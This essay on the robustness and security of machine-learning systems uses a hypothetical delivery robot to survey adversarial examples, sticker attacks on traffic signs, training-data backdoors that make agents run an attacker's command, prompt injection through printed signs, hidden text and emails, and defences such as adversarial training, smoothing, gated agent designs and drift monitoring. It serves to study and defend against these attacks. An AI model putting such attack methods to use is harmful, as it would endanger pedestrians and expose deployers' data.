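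$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The shape of a dog's ears would pass both tests, while a faint texture that is common in photographs of dogs might pass only the first. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally because it counts only correct answers.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then altered each training picture slightly so that the classifier put it in a different category, and changed the label to match. For example, a picture that anyone would call a dog now had the label "cat". They trained a new model only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

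If the alterations had been meaningless glitches of the first classifier, the new model should have learned nothing useful from them. When the experimenters picked the false categories at random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. Traces of visible features might have leaked into those labels, so in a stricter version the experimenters gave every picture of one category the same false label. Anything visible to a person then pointed the model towards a wrong answer, but it still scored 43.7%. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about what the pictures show.

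This makes it harder to call the vulnerability the developer's mistake. The model learned real patterns in the data, and a developer who prevents it from using them may lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other causes might exist, and later work has found some. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacked model with four others that differed only in their random starting points. Some adversarial examples changed the answers of all the models, which suggests that they used patterns in the data. Others changed only the attacked model's answer, so they were blind spots of that one copy. Random crops, flips and colour changes of the kind used in training restored the correct answer for about 86% of these blind spots, whereas about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples still worked after such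 changes. Very small alterations often produced blind spots, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data.

A third account starts from how networks store information. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that a network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions. One common image classifier separates 1,000 categories using 512 dimensions. The concepts therefore overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Ordinary pictures activate few concepts at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can combine many in ways that natural pictures never do. In small networks built to have this overlap, the researchers predicted the best attack from the geometry of the concepts alone, and a standard search found attacks that closely matched the prediction.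 They conclude that overlap is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause.

These explanations are largely compatible, though *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) states that none is widely accepted. In all of them, the weakness results from normal training, so a developer can follow good practice and still release a vulnerable model. But researchers have published such attacks for more than a decade, so a developer can't claim to be surprised by the weakness.

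### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker often doesn't need access to the target, because many adversarial examples built against one model also fool another. Researchers call this transfer. Models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five other network designs on their mislabelled pictures. The more a design learned from the pictures, the more often attacks on the original model fooled it. In small networks built by Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangements of concepts became more alike.

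Attacks also transfer to large commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using only freely available image models, then tested them on ten leading commercial models they had not queried while making the alterations. On average, 77.1% of the attacks succeeded, with success rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

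Some newer models resist particular attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small models in the GPT-5 series were more robust than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. But a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. An earlier method that used the same open models as Nie and colleagues had succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 29.1% of the time. If the robot's developer keeps the model secret, an attack is harder to prepare but still possible.

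### Altered road signs

To fool a classifier, a sticker on a real sign has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore searched for a pattern that worked on average across many photographs of the same sign. They restricted it to patches that looked like graffiti and to colours a printer could reproduce. Their black and white stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. An attendant who saw such a sign on a screen would probably take the stickers for vandalism and have no reason to stop the robot.

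The researchers had built that classifier and knew its inner workings. Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding signs on four car models from leading brands in the United States. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks designed for one machine learning model were used against another. Yet an attack worked every time against one function of one commercial system.

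Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. The cars stored a sign once they had detected it and kept it until they had passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the model at every look. If an attack succeeds at 90% of looks and the car takes 20 independent looks, the probability that the sign stays hidden is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If that attack succeeds at only 10% of looks, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 20 is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Real looks are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

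In the sticker version of the robot's accident, we need to know more than whether the model could be fooled. The same fooled model may be harmless or dangerous, depending on how the developer combined successive readings and what else the robot checked before it entered the crossing.

### How a little poisoned data can matter

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning a tiny fraction of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, the poison made up 0.00016%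 of the training text. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed. The extra clean data probably made little difference because it rarely contains the trigger, so little of it contradicts what the poisoned documents teach.

Later work produced a more dangerous effect than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a training collection, a far larger share than in the earlier work, and then turned the resulting models into agents using only clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, 92.7% of test requests led the largest agent to run the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability and almost never ran the command without the trigger, so a robot developer who bought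 a ready-made model and checked only its accuracy would not detect the backdoor.

An attacker would still have to get the material into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public comments on websites, by simulating the process without posting anything. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance per page. That is small, but it would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one large training collection. None of the text placed in adverts got through.

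The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to attack. Hu and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in agents of different sizes, and the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues gave models a general bias towards one company over another, and found that later clean training removed more of the bias from larger models. The two studies used different attacks, models and training, so we can't safely assume that either result holds for the leading commercial models.

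If a model reads the web while answering, an attacker does not have to wait for its next training run. A journalist published a made-up ranking of the reporters best at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, according to Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Despite that title, the speed suggests that the chatbots looked up the page rather than trained on it.

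### Prompt injection and ordinary software flaws

Text that a model looks up can also contain instructions. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, whether they came from the developer, the user or an outside document. A developer can mark part of this text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but the prediction mechanism doesn't enforce this.

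Prompt injection resembles an older flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that programmers fixed the older flaw by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

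Most ordinary software flaws are in particular lines of code. A programmer can correct those lines, send the correction to every customer and confirm that the old attack no longer works. Filtering out a known malicious phrase protects a language model much less, because an attacker can reword it in countless ways. Similarly, correcting a vision model's answer to one altered sign leaves other alterations untested. A developer can and often should fix the software around a model, but a patch to the model itself provides less assurance than a patch to ordinary software.

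David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that has powers its attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf. A customer of the courier firm can't redirect other people's parcels, but a language model that reads the delivery notes and directs the parcels can. David C advises using controls outside the model to limit what the system can do, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

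Bush and Gray write in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert from July 2026, that no current technique reliably stops a determined attacker's injection at the model level. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, likewise warns against relying on detection alone. It adds that agents can store an injected instruction in memory and act on it much later, which may make the original source hard to find.

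A printed sign can deliver an injection to a robot that uses a model that processes both images and text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed readable signs where such systems would see them and searched for the wording, colour and position that worked best. Under the best settings, they redirected a real robotic vehicle in at least 87% of trials. In one driving test, the system ignored a one-word sign and correctly stopped for pedestrians, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. If the delivery robot used such a model, the attacker would need only a printer and some practice on a similar system, without knowing how the robot's own model works.

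### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Bush and Gray describe a Brazilian labour case in which two lawyers put white text on the white background of a court petition. A person would not see it, but software would read it as an instruction to respond to the petition only superficially. The lawyers changed only their own document. Galileu, an AI tool that helps the court's judges draft decisions, detected the hidden text and blocked it. In May 2026 the court fined the lawyers R$84,000, about $16,500, holding that inserting the text was misconduct whether or not it worked.

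Hidden text is also appearing in job applications. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real CVs, about 1% of which contained hidden text. More than 90% of those insertions were invented skills or experience, not instructions to the software.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, meant that a single malicious email could make the assistant send out private company data without any action by the user. The assistant did not separate an outsider's text from its user's instructions, and it could both read private files and send data out. The weakness was serious, but Bush and Gray name no victim or stolen data.

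The largest loss Bush and Gray describe began with access tokens, which work like passwords, stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. In August 2025 an attacker used them to reach customer data that more than 700 organisations kept in Salesforce, a widely used sales system. The attacker did not fool Drift's model, which worked normally throughout. The failure was in the security of the tokens and in the standing access that so many organisations had given to one supplier's tool. Bush and Gray conclude that firms should treat any AI tool with such access as a privileged account. Each deployer decides how much access to grant, and that decision limits the damage whether an attacker deceives the model or steals its tokens.

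## What should developers do before release, and how much does it help?

Nobody can test whether a system is robust in general, so a developer should begin by writing down the operating conditions and the threat model. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to break "robustness" down into measurable conditions, and then to set a requirement for each that the system either meets or fails. It uses the example of a driverless regional train. Fog and heavy rain matter a great deal for the train, but not for a vehicle that never leaves a factory building.

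The requirement "the robot waits correctly at 99% of crossings where snow hides at least half of the markings" is specific enough for the courier firm to know what it is buying, unlike "the robot works in winter." Schnitzer and colleagues concede that researchers haven't settled how finely a developer should describe the operating conditions. A coarse word such as "snow" doesn't distinguish fresh powder from grey slush, while a very fine description creates more conditions than anyone can test.

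For language models, NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests setting the threat model by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If the model that reads delivery notes can change addresses and issue refunds, the developer should assume that a malicious note can do both. For the robot's camera, a threat model specific enough to test might be a stranger who has a printer, can cover a tenth of any sign, and has never seen the model.

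### Data from the places of use

Researchers have proposed many training methods to help models handle shift when the developer has no data from the new setting. The evidence for them is weak, since the three that Koh and colleagues tried in WILDS generally did no better than ordinary training.

Better data has helped more than cleverer training methods. Adding pictures from the new conditions improved results on the WILDS satellite task. A much broader training collection also helped D'Amour and colleagues' larger classifier, though it still misclassified nearly half of the unusual photographs. So a developer who can get data from the city where the robot will work should do that before trying those methods.

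Local data can take a long time to collect. A developer who signs a contract in September can't photograph the city's snow until winter. Pictures from another snowy city would help, and simulated snow might too. However, Schnitzer and colleagues list synthetic data as a safety concern because models trained on it may not perform as expected in use. The developer can reduce that risk by training on simulated snow but testing only on real snow. If no pictures of real snow are available, the developer should exclude snow from the operating conditions until they are.

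The developer should also hold back whole cities and months for testing, which gives a better idea than a random split of how the robot will do in a new city or season. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training pictures into the test. The developer should then report results for each site, period and group of people separately, because an average can hide a condition in which the robot always fails.

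Such tests need a lot of data. If the robot fails at a fraction $p$ of snowy crossings, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent crossings without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$ this is about 5%, so 300 crossings without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Five districts, four kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting make 40 combinations, so testing 300 crossings in each takes 12,000 crossings.

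The developer has to test weather, district and lighting in combination, since the regional gap in the satellite data appeared only in data from later years. Someone has to choose the combinations that seem most dangerous, and the developer should record who chose them and why. The tests also have to use the exact version of the model that will be sold, since another version with the same score on ordinary tests may do much worse in snow.

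### Adversarial training

The best-established way to harden a model against altered inputs is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training. Write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers and $\Delta$, as before, for the changes an attacker may make. The developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y\big)\Big]$$

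The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. For each batch of pictures, the training program searches for the permitted change that increases the error most, usually in several small steps. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the model does better on the altered pictures. If the search takes ten steps, each batch needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. The search may miss the worst change, so the trained model resists the attacks the program found but isn't guaranteed to resist others.

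RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares hardened models using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's hardened models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three collections of photographs.

| Photographs | Change allowed to each colour value | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model on clean pictures |
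|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 steps out of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 steps out of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 steps out of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These were still the leading results in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Even the best ImageNet model gets more than a third of the pictures wrong under changes that people would barely notice.

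The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to hardening, because the best ordinary models often have different designs or more training data. Bunzel therefore compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On clean pictures, the hardened models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 models hardened against a weaker attacker, the loss was only 3.5 points, so a developer whose threat model assumes a stronger attacker should expect to lose more accuracy.

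Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The average hardened ImageNet model scores 46.7% under attack, and suppose that an ordinary model scores nearly zero. If a fraction $q$ of inputs are attacks and every mistake does equal harm, hardening pays only when

$$46.7\,q > 8.5\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 15%. If a mistake under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. That could well describe a fraud detector, where each successful attack is a theft. But a robot that enters a crossing wrongly can break a wrist whether stickers or snow caused the mistake, and nobody expects stickers on 15% of signs. If these averages carried over to the robot, hardening its vision model could injure more pedestrians than it protected. They may not carry over, but a developer who skips adversarial training isn't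 necessarily careless.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing ten RobustBench models with several kinds of change exposed worst-case failures that the usual test misses. Some of those changes were nearly ten times larger than the ones on the leaderboard, so some failure was to be expected. Even so, a high RobustBench score measures resistance to faint changes across the whole picture, and it is little evidence that a model can withstand a large sticker on part of it.

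### Randomised smoothing and formal proofs

With randomised smoothing, a developer can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and lets the model vote. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. The winner then stays the same for any change smaller than

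$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For 0.9 the position is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, and for 0.1 it is 1.28 below. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The proof limits how far an attacker can move the votes. Changing the picture by a distance $d$ shifts the noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. At a distance of 0.64, the copies have shifted by 1.28 standard deviations, so the winner's share could drop from 90% to 50% and the runner-up's could rise from 10% to 50%. At any shorter distance, the winner is still ahead. This holds for every possible change of that size, however the attacker chooses it.

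The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 values. If a change at the certified radius of 0.64 is spread evenly across them, each value moves by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. A small sticker that changes 1,000 values by 0.5 each produces a distance of about 16, roughly 25 times the certified radius. The guarantee holds within that radius, but it doesn't cover the attack in the robot's case.

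The certificate also doesn't cover snow. It guarantees that the model's answer won't change, even if that answer was wrong from the start, so a model that confidently misreads a snowy crossing can receive a certificate for its mistake. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing usually certifies only some of the inputs. The system estimates the probabilities by sampling, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Running the model on a thousand noisy copies also takes a thousand times the computation of running it on one, which may be too slow for a robot that has to decide quickly.

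In formal verification, a solver analyzes the network's calculations, rather than testing a sample of inputs, and tries to prove that no input within a stated range produces a forbidden output. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Inconclusive results are a serious problem for large models. Vassilev and colleagues report that heavy computation, poor scaling and the limited set of supported operations restrict the use of these methods. They may suit a small network that controls the robot's brakes better than the large one that processes its pictures.

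### Tests by attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may work only against those attacks. An adaptive attack is a stricter test, because the attacker studies the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another team later used adaptive attacks to bypass 13 published defences. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to also try to break it.

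Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give forbidden help, using general search methods tuned to each defence and people to guide the search. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success near zero for the majority. A supplier's claim that a filter blocks 99% of attacks therefore means little unless the supplier also says who attacked it and how hard they tried.

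Even in routine tests, a classifier's measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that, in new tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one hardened classifier had an accuracy of 48.4% under a single 100-step attack but 42.4% under the stronger AutoAttack.

Public contests test how well complete agents resist many motivated attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on several model families.

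These rates are far below 90%, but they are per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and newer models have replaced those in the contest. Still, a courier firm that handles thousands of delivery notes a day can't treat a rate of 0.5% as safe if one successful attack redirects a van full of parcels.

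Developers can arrange such tests for their own products. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan repeatedly held public contests of this kind between late 2025 and August 2026, with leading AI developers as partners. The robot's developer could do something similar on a small scale by giving a few outsiders a robot and a printer for a week on a closed street.

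### Filters and restricted designs for agents

Developers try to keep a language model from obeying injected instructions by filtering its inputs, marking outside text as data, or training the model to rank the operator's instructions above a stranger's. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls probabilistic because they make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. Filtering is especially hard when an attack looks like ordinary business, since, as *ToolFence* (2026) points out, an injected instruction can use the same vocabulary as a harmless one. For example, "Please leave at number 14" could be a harmless request or an injected instruction.

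In a restricted design, developers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what can happen as a result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In a direct comparison, *AgentSecBench* (2026) found that access controls stopped one customer's data from leaking to another, while marking the untrusted text left much of the leak in place.

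CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies the principle by separating the plan from the data. Suppose a dispatcher asks an agent to read the day's delivery notes and send each parcel to its registered address. CaMeL turns the request into a short program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a security policy. A note that reads "send everything to 14 Mill Lane" can't add a step to the program, and the policy can block any address that came from a note. The Frontier Model Forum describes this guarantee as deterministic, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. However, someone still has to write the right policy, and this one would also block a customer's genuine request to leave a parcel next door.

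*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a related design, in which a gate between the agent and its tools issues a short-lived permit for each action after checking, for example, that the recipient of a payment didn't come only from untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with 949 attacked cases, attack success fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. The attacks that still succeeded either aimed only at what the agent wrote, which a gate on actions can't stop, or went through gaps in the policy.

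With the gate in place, the agent with GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules for each type of work by hand. Progent, a rival system in which the model writes its own rules, allowed about as many attacks with GPT-4o but completed only 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for the hand-written rules. Having skilled people write the rules therefore seems to recover some of the lost task completion.

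The zero should be read with some caution because it comes from one run against a fixed set of attacks, the kind of test that made the 12 broken defences look strong. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work. There is reason to expect the gate to do better than those defences, since an attacker can't change its decisions with clever wording, but the attacker can look for a field that the policy's author forgot to label. *APPA* (2026) recorded attack success of 5.0% to 30.8% for two existing data-flow designs when the prompts encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions, though it notes that the comparison depends on how the systems were configured.

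Restrictions also tend to spread through an agent's work, because a system that tracks sensitive data has to label everything derived from it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks carried out by groups of agents. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents slowed the spread, and so did using more agents with direct links between them. But more agents means more links to monitor, from 10 among five fully connected agents to 190 among twenty. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels. An attacker may try to exploit any decision to remove one.

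Runtime overhead varies. Each permit check in AGENTCAP takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. Designs that use a second model to review each action add more overhead, as *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) acknowledges of its own design. *ToolFence* criticises CaMeL's data-flow analysis as slow.

A developer with a small budget can start by removing abilities the agent doesn't need. The Frontier Model Forum relays advice never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. The courier firm's note reader needs the notes and perhaps the addresses, but it doesn't need to send emails.

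### Abstention, safe fallback and physical limits

A robot can hand the cases its model is least certain about to the attendant. Suppose it meets 1,000 crossings and would misjudge 20 of them. If it hands over the 100 least certain cases and these include 15 of the 20 mistakes, it interrupts the attendant 100 times but makes only five mistakes in the remaining 900, which cuts its error rate from 2% to about 0.6%.

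This works only as long as the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If snow removes that tendency entirely, the 100 cases are no better than a random sample and will contain about two of the 20 mistakes. Adding a separate detector for unusual inputs provides limited help. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, and another that unfamiliar inputs can't be reliably detected when they overlap with familiar ones.

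It is therefore safer to base some decisions on information that doesn't pass through the model. If the developer has excluded snow from the operating conditions, the software can check the weather forecast and a thermometer and keep the robot from starting if snow is likely. Similarly, the robot can use a map to determine that it has reached a crossing when none is detected through the camera.

The fallback has to be safe. Stopping is usually harmless on a pavement but may be dangerous in the middle of a road, so the robot should resolve any uncertainty before it leaves the kerb. The developer also has to plan for many robots needing help at the same time. Snow reaches the whole fleet within minutes, and an attendant who can handle an occasional call from ten robots can't handle ten calls at once. A plan that relies on the attendant should include a place where robots can wait.

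Physical limits reduce the harm when all other safeguards have failed. Halving the robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy by three quarters and gives it more time to stop, but it also slows deliveries, which makes the robot less useful to the courier firm. The speed limit helps equally whether the failure is caused by snow, stickers or something nobody thought of, whereas adversarial training addresses only the stickers.

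### Known limits and the assurance case

The developer should pass on the test results, including the conditions in which the system did badly and those that nobody tested. The courier firm can act on "Not tested with snow on the ground; do not operate", but not on "Take care in bad weather". The developer should also define the measures used, because a different definition can change the score, as it did for the first Epic sepsis model. Bunzel complains that research on hardened models rarely reports how accurate an ordinary model would have been, so a buyer can't tell how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the protection.

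An assurance case brings this material together in a written argument for releasing the system. Schnitzer and colleagues quote an international standard's description of it as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a claim and explicitly sets out the argument, evidence and assumptions. For the robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on this city's pavements in any weather except snow. One supporting claim would be that it doesn't run in snow, with tests of the automatic lockout as evidence and an assumption that the forecast covers the right districts.

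Some of the decisions behind the claim have no numerical measure. For these, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requirements such as having a set number of independent experts approve the model's design. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because it may be unclear how that component affects the safety of the whole system. For example, a vision model that meets a 99% threshold may still be unsafe in a robot that makes hundreds of crossings a day.

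In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) apply the method to language models, assuming that some attacks will succeed. They include counter-arguments in the assurance case, so that a newly discovered attack defeats a particular claim and the developer has to revise it. For the robot, someone might object that meltwater can freeze overnight and hide the markings under ice even when no snow is forecast. The developer then has to add a safeguard or narrow the main claim.

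Neither work measures whether systems with an assurance case cause fewer accidents. Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate their method with a single train project, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues give two worked examples. A weak argument can also look impressive in a formal document. An assurance case is more clearly useful as a record of what the developer knew and assumed, and of who accepted the remaining risk.

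### Recognised practice and the evidence behind it

Official guidance on robustness is still fairly limited. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence against altered inputs that have held up, but say all three reduce accuracy and require more computation. They say current defences against prompt injection don't give full protection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that attacks are possible. Their taxonomy is voluntary and, they say, sets no legal standard.

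The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess a neural network's robustness. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, would be the most useful for the sort of testing the robot needs, but it isn't finished. BSI published the British edition of the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, in February 2026. Voting on the draft has closed, and ISO lists the standard as under development. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) offers a broader checklist that links the Act's robustness article to stress tests, drift detection, adversarial testing and human fallback.

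Such guidance can include practices with little evidence that they prevent harm, and omit practices with good evidence. The evidence is strongest for testing a model where it will be used, because the same model has repeatedly performed very differently in different hospitals and regions. Adaptive testing also has strong support, since it has exposed flaws in dozens of defences that had passed weaker tests. Adversarial training and smoothing have been shown to work against the small changes they cover, but that evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of change, such as stickers or snow.

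Restricted agent designs come next. They have sound reasoning and good benchmark results behind them, but they haven't yet faced enough determined attackers. Developers adopt assurance cases, written threat models and most fallback plans on judgement. This is reasonable because these practices cost little compared with an injury, and some are needed before any test can begin. An injured pedestrian would therefore have a stronger complaint against a developer who never tried the robot in the city's winter than against one who decided, for stated reasons, not to use adversarial training.

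## Who can detect, trace and repair a failure after release?

Once the robots are on the streets, the courier firm knows things the developer doesn't, such as which routes they take, when it snowed, what customers complained about and how often the attendant pressed stop. The developer has the training pictures, the model and the means to retrain it. If the robots start to hesitate at one crossing in November, the firm can see that something is wrong but not whether the training data included anything like that crossing. The developer could probably find out in an afternoon if it had pictures of the crossing.

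Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe the same gap in automated hiring, lending and customer service. They think EU law is getting better at settling which organisation must explain a decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. The company using the system, its software provider, the cloud provider and the supplier of the underlying model may each hold part of that evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the model looked up, the settings, or the processing that turned the model's output into a decision.

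Suppliers also update or replace the models they host. If the courier firm rents the model that reads its delivery notes and the supplier replaces that model in October, the firm can't rerun a September decision to see what went wrong. Only the supplier might still have the old version.

A deployer can sometimes detect a failure without access to the model. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model needed only its scores and the patients' records. Finding out why a model fails usually takes more than scores and records.

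### Detecting drift

The most direct way to monitor a model is to count its mistakes, but this requires correct answers, which may arrive late or never. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays. In a hospital, a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the illness, and the record then shows a false alarm.

Nobody routinely labels a robot's crossings, so the courier firm would have to pay someone to check a sample. Suppose the fleet makes 5,000 crossings a day, the firm checks 50, and snow raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. The checker should then find about two mistakes a day instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. After two weeks the total should be about 28 instead of 14, which is unlikely to be chance, but by then the fleet will have made about 1,400 extra mistakes.

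Many firms therefore monitor the inputs too, since these need no correct answers. A common measure, especially in lending, is the population stability index. The developer sorts the training data into bins and records the share $p_i$ in each. The deployer sorts recent data into the same bins and records the share $q_i$. The index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose half of the training pictures are dark and half are bright, but 70% of November's pictures are dark. Then

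$$\text{PSI} = (0.7-0.5)\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + (0.3-0.5)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17$$

A rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another, because both give a positive term. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so 0.17 is worth a closer look. These thresholds don't account for sample size. With ten bins and only 100 pictures in each sample, chance alone gives an average value of about 0.18.

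The courier firm could calculate the index itself if the developer gave it the bin boundaries and the training shares. That is a short list of numbers, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over any pictures.

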